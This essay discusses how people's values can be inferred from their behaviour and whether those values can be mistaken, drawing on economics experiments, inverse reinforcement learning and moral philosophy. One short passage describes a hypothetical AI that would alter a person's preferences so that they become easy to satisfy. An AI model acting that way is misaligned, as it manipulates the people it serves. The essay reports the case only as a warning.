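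Lichtenstein and Slovic came to think that people often construct a preference when asked for it, out of whatever the question brings to mind. If so, neither the choice nor the price need be an error, since there was no earlier ranking for either to misrepresent. An economist who tries to purify such a preference has no underlying preference to recover.

People construct only some of their preferences when asked about them. Kanwal and Tran describe experiments in which people came to like an option more because they had chosen it, but this happened most often when their preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. A mother wants her children to survive before any researcher asks her. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) draws on research in which people turn latent values into concrete preferences by reflecting on them. Anna's love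 of her children and of surgery may be settled before anyone asks about it, but she may work out only when asked whether running a ward is worth six more hours a week. If an economist asks how much the hospital would have to pay her to give up a Thursday evening, she may name a figure that she didn't have in mind until he asked.

### Three surgeons with one timetable

Defaults, framing and construction make values hard to infer because people choose inconsistently. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a problem that would remain even if we could predict everything a person would ever do. The paper concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to infer someone's goals from her observed behaviour.

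They divide a person into two parts. A reward function R represents what she values by giving every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p represents how she gets from values to actions, including all her biases and habits. It turns a reward function into a policy π, a complete rule for what to do in each situation, so p(R) = π. The observer knows π and wants to find R.

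Suppose Anna's policy is to stay late on ordinary evenings and go home when one of her children has a concert, which happens about one evening in ten. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy from the start, so watching her for longer won't help. At least three combinations of planner and reward fit it perfectly:

| Anna as | Planner | Reward | What a helper should do |
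|---|---|---|---|
| a rational lover of work, except on concert nights | takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | leave her timetable alone |
| an anti-rational lover of home | takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | send her home on ordinary evenings |
| a creature of habit | produces the same timetable whatever the reward | 0 for everything | nothing, since no outcome is better for her |

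The second Anna always does the opposite of what she wants. She would love an ordinary evening at home and would rather miss the concerts, but she goes to them instead.

Many other combinations would fit too. For any policy and any reward function, we can define a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. Anna's timetable is therefore compatible with her valuing anything, including the colour of the corridors. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier result to show that, whatever policy someone trying to help her follows, there is some reward function under which it would lose her at least half as much as the worst mistake the helper could have made.

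Scientists often have several theories that fit the same evidence, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. It looks as if it should help here, because a surgeon who unfailingly does the opposite of what she wants sounds like a needlessly complicated idea. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a combination by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then argue as follows:

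1. Given any combination that fits Anna's policy, one short instruction recovers the policy: apply the planner to the reward. So no combination that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, a few more lines of code are enough to produce any of the combinations in the table. For the creature of habit, we need only a planner that always outputs the policy and a reward of zero.
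3. All three are therefore about as simple as a combination that fits her policy can be.

Even if we had found the right combination, we couldn't use Occam's razor to distinguish it from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs back before it starts, Anna's behaviour will be the same and the program will be only slightly longer.

Her friends might say instead that she loves her children and her work, in that order, but underestimates how long things take and finds it hard to say no to colleagues. To write this as a program, we would have to specify how strong each weakness is and when it affects her. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A full description of the participants would have to explain, among other things,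 why the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

People also disagree about what is irrational, and a person may assess her own values differently if the questions come in a different order. Any sensible description of Anna therefore contains a lot of information that isn't in her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that such a description is probably more complex than the absurd ones, but they don't prove it. The argument about reversing the signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

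A program's length depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the sensible description of Anna was the shortest, but they would first need to know which description was sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that their result holds if we count a program's running time as well as its length.

### Choosing between the three

Nobody who knows Anna would take the second or third description seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is because people share assumptions about one another that they can't have learned from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions. For Anna, we might assume that:

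- people pursue what they value more often than they avoid it;
- if missing something upsets a person, she values it;
- what people sincerely say about their priorities, when calm, is roughly right.

The first rules out the anti-rational Anna, and the second rules out the creature of habit if missed suppers upset her. The third supports her friends' description over the description of her as someone who simply loves work.

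We can't avoid such assumptions by asking Anna what she values, because her answers are part of her behaviour. A complete policy includes what she tells her sister on the phone. If Anna is a rational lover of work, she says that her children come first because saying so has a reward of 1. If she is a creature of habit, she says it out of habit.

The assumptions are normative because they determine what counts as a mistake. Someone who denied all three could still predict everything Anna does. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

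The label fits some of the assumptions better than others. The assumption that people tend to be upset when they lose what they value sounds like ordinary psychology, and we might hope to confirm it by studying the mind directly. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this possibility using the example of Alice, a poker player who calls with a very strong hand. She may want to win the money, and have judged from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to charm her opponent by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. If we could read the program she was running, we could see whether she based her estimate on the cards or on his manner, and whether she called because she expected to win or because she expected to lose.

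This works only if we know what the parts of the program represent, which is much harder to find out for a brain. We would also have to decide which of Anna's mental processes count as valuing and which as interference with it. Frankfurt and Watson disagreed about that, and they could have kept disagreeing even with a complete map of her brain.

Later researchers have mostly tried to find good assumptions to add. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed that a machine could learn a person's biases along with her preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that it would learn the biases correctly unless something limited the kinds of error it considered. They recommend treating people as resource-rational, meaning that they make good use of limited time and mental effort. The anti-rational Anna would then be very unlikely, because she uses great skill to find the worst option every time.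 This assumption would help a machine make better guesses about people, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because it is itself added to the evidence of their behaviour.

### When people correct themselves

Many people would also accept the assumption that if they see that two of their own choices conflict and change one, the choice they changed was a mistake. Economists have run experiments to see what people do when they have the chance to notice and revise conflicting choices.

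Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested 110 people, mainly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They first showed participants six rules of rational choice, each as a pattern of coloured circles that stood for unspecified lotteries. Under one rule, transitivity, someone who chooses A over B and B over C should also choose A over C. Participants decided whether to let each rule choose for them or to choose for themselves, and real money could depend on the answer. About 85 per cent let the rule choose. To check that participants weren't just agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered them the opposite of each rule, and only about 10 per cent accepted.

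The participants then chose between actual lotteries, which the researchers had selected because people tend to break the rules when faced with them. For example, one screen offered a 20 per cent chance of $10 or a 40 per cent chance of $6, and another added a 20 per cent chance of $7. The added lottery is plainly worse than the same chance of $10, so it shouldn't affect which of the other two someone prefers, but some people took the $10 lottery when there were three options and the $6 lottery when there were two. People who wanted to follow a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had preferred to choose for themselves, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

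Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed participants each conflict between a rule they had adopted and the lotteries they had chosen. Participants could change their lottery choices, give up the rule, do both or do neither. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of cases, gave up the rule in 13 per cent and left the conflict in place in 37 per cent.

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 students at Cornell University to make hypothetical retirement investments, and 237 returned for a second session two to four weeks later. The researchers showed participants pairs of their own choices and let them reconsider. Those who attended both sessions revised inconsistent choices 46.0 per cent of the time, but consistent ones only 1.9 per cent of the time, so they weren't changing their answers merely because someone had asked about them. By the end, the share of possible inconsistencies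 had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent. Circular preferences, in which someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, had fallen from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent.

The one exception was a rule that Benjamin and colleagues call the irrelevance of background counterfactuals, which says that a choice should not be affected by comparing it with what might have happened instead. Participants showed no sign of moving towards this rule, and may have thought that such comparisons do matter.

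More recent work suggests that people correct themselves in fewer cases than these results imply. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment and ran a replication with 451 people that focused on the rule about irrelevant alternatives. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six, transitivity and the rule about irrelevant alternatives. They suggest that people may not recognize violations of the more demanding rules even when someone points them out. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) raises another possibility, that people consider their violations rational and keep them on purpose. If so, economists are wrong to treat the rules as a standard of rationality.

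A revision is a correction only if the later choice has more authority than the earlier one. Nielsen and Rehbeck call this their key assumption and defend it by arguing that people have more information by then. Benjamin and colleagues appeal to what a person would prefer after full deliberation, so their method depends on idealization, which has the difficulties Enoch and Carlsmith pointed out. This matters little when someone discovers that she has ranked three lotteries in a circle, but more when she reconsiders how to divide her life between her family and her work.

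We could still try the experiment on Anna by showing her the conflict between her timetable and her statement that her children matter more. If she immediately asked the hospital to change her shifts, we would have some reason to call the long hours a mistake by her own standards. If she withdrew the statement, we would have some reason to think it never described her values. But she has known about both for years and has not resolved the conflict.

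### What people click on

Social media companies infer preferences from behaviour on an enormous scale. In 2023, Twitter ranked the posts in users' feeds by predicting which ones they would engage with, for example by replying to a post or viewing it for at least two minutes. Internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on Twitter with this ranking than with a feed of the latest posts from accounts they followed. On a simple theory of revealed preference, that would show they preferred the ranked feed.

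In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of posts for each of 806 users: the first ten in the engagement ranking and the ten latest from accounts the user followed. They showed each user both sets in random order and asked, among other things, whether they wanted to see posts like these. Overall, users rated the posts from the engagement ranking slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political posts among the latest. Posts from the engagement ranking also expressed more anger than the latest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24.

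So people's engagement differed somewhat from their stated wishes on politics and roughly matched them on everything else. A man who can't stop reading a furious argument about immigration may sincerely wish it hadn't been in his feed. He is in much the same position as Anna, who wishes she felt less drawn to work.

What users say they want may not be what they truly value. Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made up of the ten posts, out of about twenty, that each user most wanted to see. Its posts were less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement ranking, mainly because fewer came from the other political side and fewer were hostile to the user's own side. Hostility towards the user's opponents was about as common as in the engagement ranking. The researchers warn that they had few posts to choose from, and that their participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats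 than Twitter users in general. Still, someone who asks for a feed like this may be expressing a prejudice he would be embarrassed to defend.

### Systems that change what they measure

AI companies commonly train their models on human feedback by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, argue that this method treats a deep moral commitment the same as a passing taste. They analysed what 1,500 people wrote, in their own words, about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, but some people meant that the model should cite sources, others that it should rely on experts, and others that it should be willing to express unpopular views. Two people could therefore pick the same answer from a pair while wanting quite different things. The descriptions were short and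 written quickly, so they may also have missed what the respondents would have said after more thought.

Blair and colleagues tried to give people time to think. In two small studies with 30 participants in total, a language model discussed examples with each person, suggested what might lie behind their judgments and proposed other features to consider. In one study, participants judged whether a character in a simple farming game was behaving respectfully. A model with access to these conversations predicted people's judgments 9 to 12 per cent more accurately than one without. But the participants made those judgments after the conversations, so some of the improvement may have come from the conversations shaping the standards people then used.

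That possibility is central to Kanwal and Tran's argument. They think AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so developers shouldn't treat preferences as fixed targets. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of what could go wrong if they do. Suppose a machine is trying to satisfy someone's preferences and could alter her to pursue something very easy to get. If it assigned even a small probability to her having really valued this all along, it might calculate that altering her was the best way to satisfy her.

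Kanwal and Tran propose that developers pay attention to how people's preferences change over time. For example, the changes should be coherent, rest on accurate beliefs, come about without manipulation, and be ones people can endorse on reflection. These aims are sensible, but they are versions of the tests of endorsement, origin and idealization. A developer who adopted them would have to decide whether Beth's gratitude to the dean counts as endorsement, and which of Anna's two months is the better guide.

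Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have an AI system follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on. A good assistant could keep Anna's diary without a theory of what she truly values. It could tell her that her daughter's concert is on Thursday and ask before booking a meeting at the same time. It would still have to decide whether to mention the concert once or every morning until Thursday, and that choice might affect whether she goes.

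## Whether a standard outside the person can make a value wrong

The man who has spent ten years trying to ruin a former business partner could pass every test so far, as long as more information wouldn't change his mind. Most people would still say he is wrong to care about his partner's ruin. If they are right, he fails some standard, and philosophers disagree about whether it comes from reason, human nature, facts about value, or only the people judging him.

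### What Hume left open to criticism

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason cannot fault what a person wants for its own sake. Reason, as he understood it, discovers what is true. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but he thought desires represent nothing, so they can't be false and reason has nothing in them to correct. He accepted that it isn't against reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, or to knowingly prefer a smaller good to a larger one.

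Hume made two exceptions. A desire may depend on a false belief about what exists, as with the plastic apple, or a person may choose means that won't achieve her end, as with the antibiotics. Even then, he held, strictly speaking, only the judgment is unreasonable, and the desire disappears once the person sees her mistake. If the vengeful man wrongly thinks that an anonymous letter will bankrupt his partner, Hume can criticize him for sending it but can't call his wish for the bankruptcy unreasonable.

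This still leaves room for criticism. Hume thought that we call a trait vicious because we disapprove of it when we set our own interests aside and consider it from a general point of view. From that point of view, nearly everyone disapproves of vindictiveness. So a follower of Hume can tell the man that he is vindictive and has done great harm, but she can't tell him that better reasoning would have shown him something he missed.

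### Pain on a Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit tried to describe a preference that is irrational even though it involves no factual mistake. He imagined a man who cares equally about every part of his future, except that he is indifferent to pleasure and pain on future Tuesdays. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. He would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the pain will be his and how bad it will be, and he has no superstitions about Tuesdays.

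His preferences could cost him money. On Monday he would pay £10 to swap a mild operation on Wednesday for an agonizing one on Tuesday, and just after midnight he would pay £500 to swap back. He would end up £510 poorer with the operation he started with, and he could have foreseen this. But he could avoid the loss by signing a contract on Monday that made the first swap irreversible. He would then spend Tuesday in agony, which is what bothers people about the case.

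The sudden change at midnight complicates the example. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts the philosopher Sharon Street's point that the man's earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self suffer. We could remove the conflict by supposing that he doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays even while he feels it, but then his choice no longer looks odd. Patients on morphine sometimes report that they still feel pain but no longer mind it, and anyone who expected to be in that state on Tuesday would be sensible to book the operation for then.

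A critic of Hume needs the example of a man who hates the agony he feels on Tuesday but still thinks, while suffering it, that he was right to ignore it on Monday. His preferences are consistent and his pain is real, but most of us think he has gone wrong, because agony matters whichever day it comes. This judgment assumes that future agony gives him a reason to avoid it whether or not he cares about it now. Hume's followers deny that, and can do so without contradicting themselves. If the example supports anything, it supports a standard of value that doesn't depend on the man's attitudes, but it doesn't show that rationality alone rules out his indifference.

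The same point applies when *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* uses Parfit's example to question whether almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Greater intelligence would cure the man only if there were a truth about agony for him to discover and discovering it would change what he wanted.

### A perfectly consistent Caligula

Street thinks a person's reasons depend on what follows from her own values, together with the facts. Critics of such views often bring up a Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible, and whose other attitudes all fit with this aim. By Street's standard, he has reason to torture people for fun. She accepts this, but thinks it becomes less shocking when we imagine him in detail. The real emperor presumably wanted admiration, feared his guards and was fond of somebody, so his cruelty probably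 conflicted with much else he valued. An ideally coherent Caligula would have no such attachments, and would be more like a visitor from another planet than like any cruel person we have met.

Street also points out that the rest of us would still have every reason to stop him, because our reasons come from our values, not his. This answers the worry that her view leaves his victims undefended, but not the objection that a victim's screams are a reason for Caligula himself to stop, and that he is making a mistake if he can't see it.

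For ordinary people, coherence is a more demanding test than the example suggests. The vengeful man may despise bullies and want his daughter to grow up kind. If he came to see his campaign as bullying, he would have a reason of his own to give it up. But he could also resolve the conflict by ceasing to care about bullying and kindness, as the addict of twenty years resolved his when the craving had destroyed everything it conflicted with. Either change would make his values coherent, so coherence alone gives him no reason to prefer one to the other.

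### Standards from agency itself

Christine Korsgaard tried to show that Caligula can't be fully consistent, because merely by acting for reasons he commits himself to valuing other people. In outline, her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) runs as follows:

1. People can step back from their impulses, so they need a reason before they act on one.
2. They find their reasons in practical identities, which are descriptions under which they value themselves, such as "mother" or "surgeon".
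3. A person can give up any particular identity, but if she gave them all up she would have no reason to do anything.
4. She needs these identities because she is a reflective being, and Korsgaard calls this nature her humanity. If she values anything at all, she is committed to valuing her humanity.
5. Reasons are public and not private, so she is committed to valuing the humanity of other people as well.

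Philosophers have mostly attacked the last step. My headache gives me a reason to take an aspirin, and you can understand that reason without having any reason to fetch me one. Korsgaard replied by comparing reasons to words. You can't hear someone calling your name as mere noise, she says, and the same is true when someone you are tormenting asks how you would like it. This describes most people well, but Caligula may understand exactly what his victim is asking and enjoy it.

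G. A. Cohen put a different case to Korsgaard. A Mafioso lives by a code of strength and honour, and he would feel that he had betrayed himself if he failed to carry out a killing. Korsgaard replied that his obligation to the code is in a sense real, but that he has a deeper obligation to give up the role, which he would discover if he reflected further. So even on her theory, a person can be bound by his own identity and still be wrong to keep it.

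In 2006, David Enoch offered an objection that would apply even if all five steps were sound. Suppose that nobody counts as an agent unless he values humanity. Caligula can reply that he is happy to be a "shmagent", who is as much like an agent as possible but lacks this commitment. Likewise, a child who is told that she isn't really playing chess unless she tries to checkmate her opponent can answer that she prefers her own game with the same pieces. She needs a reason to play chess, and the definition of chess doesn't give her one.

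Defenders of Korsgaard's approach, called constitutivism, often reply that a player can leave the chessboard but nobody can step outside agency. Even asking whether to be an agent means looking for a reason, which is what agents do. Enoch doubts that this helps. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess all day doesn't have a reason to try to win just because he can't leave. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* offers a better reply, that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. A father has reason to feed his daughter whether or not he had any reason to become a father. But his reason comes from her hunger, not from the definition of "father". *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also argues that philosophers have overestimated the objection, because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's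 standards comes from.

Constitutivists must choose how much to require of an agent. If being an agent requires only fairly consistent aims and some effort to achieve them, the standard is very hard to escape, but Caligula meets it. If it requires respect for other people, he doesn't meet it, but he seems able to plan, act and enjoy himself without being an agent in that sense.

### Values out in the world

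Realists about value think that a standard can hold independently of everyone's attitudes. On their view, cruelty is wrong in something like the way arsenic is poisonous. People can discover this, but they might all have missed it. Part of the case for moral realism is that we argue about moral questions as though they had answers. Someone who comes to reject slavery thinks she was mistaken before, not just that her tastes have changed. She also thinks slavery would have been wrong even if everyone, including the slaves, had learned to approve of it.

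A follower of Hume can reply that she is judging that imagined world by her present disapproval. This explains her opinion of slavery, but not her belief that she may be mistaken now about something else. To explain that, he would probably have to appeal to what she would disapprove of if she were better informed and more reflective, and then say which improvements count.

Realists can also point to what it is like to acquire a value. *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* (Kirwin 2023) gives the example of learning to like Mark Rothko's paintings. It seemed to Kirwin that the paintings had always had a strange depth she had been unable to see, and not merely that she had stopped being bored by big red squares and begun to enjoy them. This is weak evidence for realism, since Beth could say the same about philosophy after the dean had her brainwashed.

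Kirwin mainly wants to solve a puzzle for people who are already realists. If values are out in the world, we might expect everyone who sees them clearly to agree, yet it seems all right for one person to love dancing and another to hate it. Thomas Nagel, a realist about much else, thought one would have to be "dotty" to find the source of such personal values in the things themselves. Kirwin thinks it may well be there. She imagines several people walking into a professor's study. The janitor notices a banana skin in the wastepaper basket, a botanist sees rare orchids on the windowsill, and a detective sees a possible crime scene. All of it is there to be seen, but each person has expertise the others lack. In the same way, a musical childhood or unusually sharp hearing may help someone appreciate Beethoven, while someone else is better at appreciating the blues.

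So a realist can accept that people with different values may all be right, but she doesn't have to accept every value. A student who sees small pink elephants among the orchids is seeing something that isn't there, rather than noticing something that others miss. The vengeful man may be making the same mistake if he sees something splendid in his partner's bankruptcy.

### What a human life needs

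In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot based the standard on the kind of creature a person is. An oak with shallow roots is defective because oaks need deep roots to stay upright. A wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't hunt with it is defective too, because wolves live by hunting together. Human beings live by relying on one another, so Foot thought that cruelty and broken promises show the same general kind of defect, but in the person's will. The vengeful man could have this defect even if he were healthy, rich and cheerful.

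John McDowell raised a difficulty by imagining a wolf that acquires the power to reason. It could ask why it should join the hunt when it can eat anyway, and telling it that wolves hunt together would not be enough. The vengeful man could ask a similar question about human beings. Foot answered that reasoning well about what to do includes taking other people's needs into account, so the vengeful man isn't entitled to demand a further reason based on his own desires. He will probably not accept this conception of good reasoning, but that doesn't make it false. Foot also has to explain which facts about human life set the standard, since people have lived by feuding as well as by cooperating.

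Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities, which she used to judge Jayamma's conditions at the brick kiln, is openly ethical and doesn't depend on biology in this way. It sets out what people need for a life worthy of human dignity, including play and relationships with others. She hopes that people with very different religious and moral outlooks could agree on it. She thinks governments should guarantee the opportunities on the list without forcing anybody to use them. A starving woman and a fasting woman may eat equally little, but only the starving woman lacks the opportunity to eat. The list is therefore a good basis for criticizing what people do to others, such as what the vengeful man does to his partner, but it is much less useful for criticizing how someone with plenty of opportunities decides to spend her life.

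### Whether there is any such standard

In *Ethics* (1977), J. L. Mackie agreed with realists that people who call cruelty wrong mean that it is objectively wrong, whatever anyone wants. But he thought that nothing is objectively right or wrong, so all such claims are false, a view known as the error theory. He argued that objective values would be unlike anything else we know of, because anyone who recognized them would have to be moved by them, whatever she had wanted before, and we would need a special faculty to detect them.

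A realist can deny the first of these claims, since the vengeful man may know perfectly well that he is doing wrong and not care. She can also point out that the argument threatens standards for belief as well as morality. We think people ought to believe what the evidence supports, even when they would rather not. If it is too strange for facts to require us to care about something, it may be just as strange for evidence to require us to believe something. In that case, it is hard to see how Mackie's own evidence could give anyone a reason to accept his theory.

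Mackie also argued from disagreement. Moral codes vary widely between societies, and he thought the best explanation is that people approve of the way of life they already take part in. They approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round. Scientists disagree too, but usually because their evidence is inadequate. Mackie found it less plausible that moral codes differ because some societies have had a better view of the same moral facts than others.

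Some moral disagreement has ordinary causes, such as self-interest and false beliefs about who can feel pain. Realists can reply that disagreement doesn't generally show that there is no fact to disagree about. Philosophers disagree just as much about the error theory, which Mackie thought was true. The argument from disagreement is strongest when people would still disagree even if everyone corrected their factual mistakes. Two thoughtful people who know the same facts might still disagree about how much a mother may favour her own children over strangers. A realist would then have to say that at least one of them is missing something, or that both views are acceptable.

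Street offered a different argument against realism in 2006, which begins from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. We care about our children, for example, at least partly because ancestors who did so left more descendants. A realist has to say how this influence is related to the independent truth about value, and Street thinks that both possible answers are bad:

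- If there is no relation, evolution has pushed our values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. We could be right only by an extraordinary coincidence.
- If there is a relation, the realist has to say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp truths about value. Street thinks this is bad science. Parents who cared for their children would have had more descendants whether or not it was true that they ought to care.

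Enoch, a realist, replied that there could be another kind of relation. If survival is at least somewhat good, then selection, by favouring attitudes that helped our ancestors survive, would have led them to value some things that really are good, even if nobody ever perceived their goodness. Street can object that Enoch has assumed a truth about value in order to defend our knowledge of such truths. But we can't show that eyesight is reliable without relying on our eyes at some point, so some assumptions of this kind may be legitimate. Enoch's reply seems better suited to very general values than to detailed moral opinions, since we can infer little about what Anna owes her patients from the value of survival.

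Other realists have defended one of the two answers that Street rejects. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. According to *Reason monolithism* (2023), T. M. Scanlon's kind of realism needs no tracking relation, so it avoids Street's version of the dilemma but runs into another.

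Philosophers remain divided. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed, 23 per cent of those invited. Of those who answered the question on morality, 62.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26.1 per cent anti-realism, while 11.8 per cent gave another answer. On a more detailed question that fewer people answered, only 5.3 per cent favoured the error theory. Opinion was more evenly divided on practical reason, where 38.7 per cent favoured an Aristotelian view, 30.6 per cent a Humean one and 18.9 per cent a Kantian one. Foot, Hume and Korsgaard, respectively, belong roughly to these traditions. Bourget and Chalmers do not offer such figures as a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophers' opinions tend to converge on it.

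Even a moral realist may not think there is an objectively correct way for Anna to live. In the same survey, 32.1 per cent considered the meaning of life objective, 33.0 per cent considered it subjective and 16.1 per cent thought it did not exist.

### Wrong, and still one's own

Even if the realists are right and the vengeful man's project is objectively wrong, the project may still be his. When his sister tells him that he shouldn't care so much about ruining somebody, she assumes that he does care. If she learned that a brain tumour had caused his hatred and that the hatred horrified him, she would stop criticizing his values and get him medical help.

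A value can also be correct without being the person's own. Philosophy is well worth pursuing, but we can still think something went wrong when Beth's dean had brainwashers instil a love of it in her. So we can't infer from whether a value is correct whether it is the person's true value or only an apparent one.

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that tyrants have little power, because although they do what seems best to them, they don't do what they want. He thinks that everyone wants what is good, and that a tyrant who has a man killed unjustly harms himself. If Socrates is right, a vengeful man's true desire is for the good, and he has mistaken revenge for a way of achieving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy describes a similar modern idea. If a person has a general desire to do what is right, or what she could justify, and she unknowingly does something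 else, then in a sense she hasn't authorized her own action.

This argument is convincing when the general desire is strong and the particular one depends on it. A nurse who gives a patient a drug only because she thinks it will help doesn't really want to give it if it is poison. But the vengeful man wants his partner's ruin because he hates his partner, not because he thinks it is good in general. If he also has a vague wish to be a good person, he has two conflicting desires, and Socrates gives no reason to treat only the vague one as his. Socrates' argument would also imply that everybody has the same true values, namely the correct ones, so we could find out what someone truly values without knowing anything about him.

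The encyclopedia entry gives another reason why people might connect self-government with getting things right. We sometimes say that someone who does a thing very badly hasn't really done it. Perhaps a person who is blind to most of the reasons that apply to her governs herself so badly that she doesn't really govern herself. But we mostly say this kind of thing as a joke. A man who burns the dinner has still cooked it, and he is responsible for the result.

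### JoJo, the dictator's son

Susan Wolf's best-known example might seem to connect morality and the self more closely. JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. He spends his childhood at his father's side, admires him and grows up to share his values. As an adult he has people imprisoned, tortured or killed on a whim, and nobody forces him to. When he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he answers that he does.

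JoJo passes Frankfurt's test and Watson's. Wolf calls views like theirs deep self views, because they hold a person responsible for what she does if her will expresses her deeper self. She doubts that JoJo is responsible, and that anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently. JoJo's problem, in her view, is that he isn't sane, rather than that he lacked control over his upbringing, since nobody has that kind of control. By sanity she means a minimal ability to recognize and appreciate the world for what it is, which includes the ability to tell right from wrong. For her, a person is fully responsible only if she can govern her actions by her desires and her desires by her deeper self, and if that deeper self is sane.

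Sider points out in *Wolf on Freedom* that, on Wolf's account, JoJo's upbringing deprived him of freedom and an ordinary good upbringing does not, solely because what JoJo learned was morally incorrect. JoJo could have a cousin whose mother is a kind ruler. The cousin could follow her around and absorb her values as devotedly and completely as JoJo did his father's, and find cruelty as unthinkable as JoJo finds mercy. On Wolf's account, the cousin would be free but JoJo would not.

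Wolf can defend the asymmetry when the issue is responsibility. It seems unfair to blame someone for failing to see what he was unable to see, and people who see correctly don't need a matching excuse. But if we used sanity to test whether a value is the person's own, we would have to settle whether it was right to torture people before we could say whether JoJo truly valued power, which is a question about JoJo. And no discovery about morality would help us find out which of the cousins cared more deeply about their parent's way of life.

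Wolf's description of such people doesn't support that use of her test. She extends her diagnosis to the slave owners of the 1850s and the Nazis of the 1930s, and says that their "deepest selves are not fully sane". If their deepest selves hold these values, the values are presumably theirs, though they may not be fully responsible for acting on them. Philosophers still discuss JoJo mainly as a problem about responsibility. For example, *Bringing the deep self back to the racecourse* uses him to illustrate how deep self views can imply that the wrong people are responsible.

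Most people may not share Wolf's judgment about responsibility. In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) showed versions of the story to students at Bowling Green State University, 30 for each version, and asked how blameworthy JoJo was on a scale from 1 to 7. When the story left out his childhood, the average was 5.8. When it included his childhood and his country was cut off from the outside world, the average fell to 4.77, but nobody said that he was not blameworthy at all. In a third version, JoJo spends a year abroad at 21 and learns that other leaders treat their subjects with respect. Faraci and Shoemaker had expected this to increase the blame, but the average was 4.93, not significantly different from the second version.

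A defender of Wolf could say that the year abroad made no difference because JoJo was unable to learn from it. Faraci and Shoemaker think the students may instead have regarded him as deeply ignorant but able to know better. Someone who doesn't know that torture is wrong may still be able to know it. Faraci and Shoemaker also acknowledge that they may have had too few participants to detect a difference. The students rated blame, not ownership, so we can't tell from the figures whether they thought JoJo's values were his own.

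Faraci and Shoemaker also object that Wolf's condition seems to assume a strong form of realism, on which sane people can recognize moral facts much as they recognize physical ones. If there are no such facts, JoJo can't lack the ability to see them. Mackie could describe JoJo's character as accurately as Wolf can, but he would have no reason to use her test.

### What follows for Anna and for a cruel man

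The views differ a good deal about settled cruelty, and much less about Anna's seventy hours:

| View | Anna's devotion to work | A man's settled cruelty |
|---|---|---|
| Hume | not contrary to reason, unless it depends on a factual mistake | the same, though we can condemn it as vicious |
| Street | right or wrong by standards that follow from her other values | not a mistake if all his values fit with it, though others have reason to stop him |
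| Korsgaard | permissible, since a surgeon can value everyone's humanity | a mistake he is committed to correcting if he values anything |
| Kirwin's realism | a response to something of real value, even if she misses other values | a mistake, if cruelty has no value to see |
| Foot | a defect if it leads her to neglect people who depend on her | a defect, however well he does out of it |
| Nussbaum | her own affair, provided she has a real opportunity to rest and see her family | unjust when it deprives others of what they need |
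| Mackie | neither correct nor incorrect | the same, though others can oppose it |
| Wolf | something she answers for if she can appreciate what is at stake | something he answers for fully only if he is able to see that it is wrong |

None of these views gives us a reason to deny that the cruel man really values cruelty, and for a realist, his valuing it is part of what is wrong with him.

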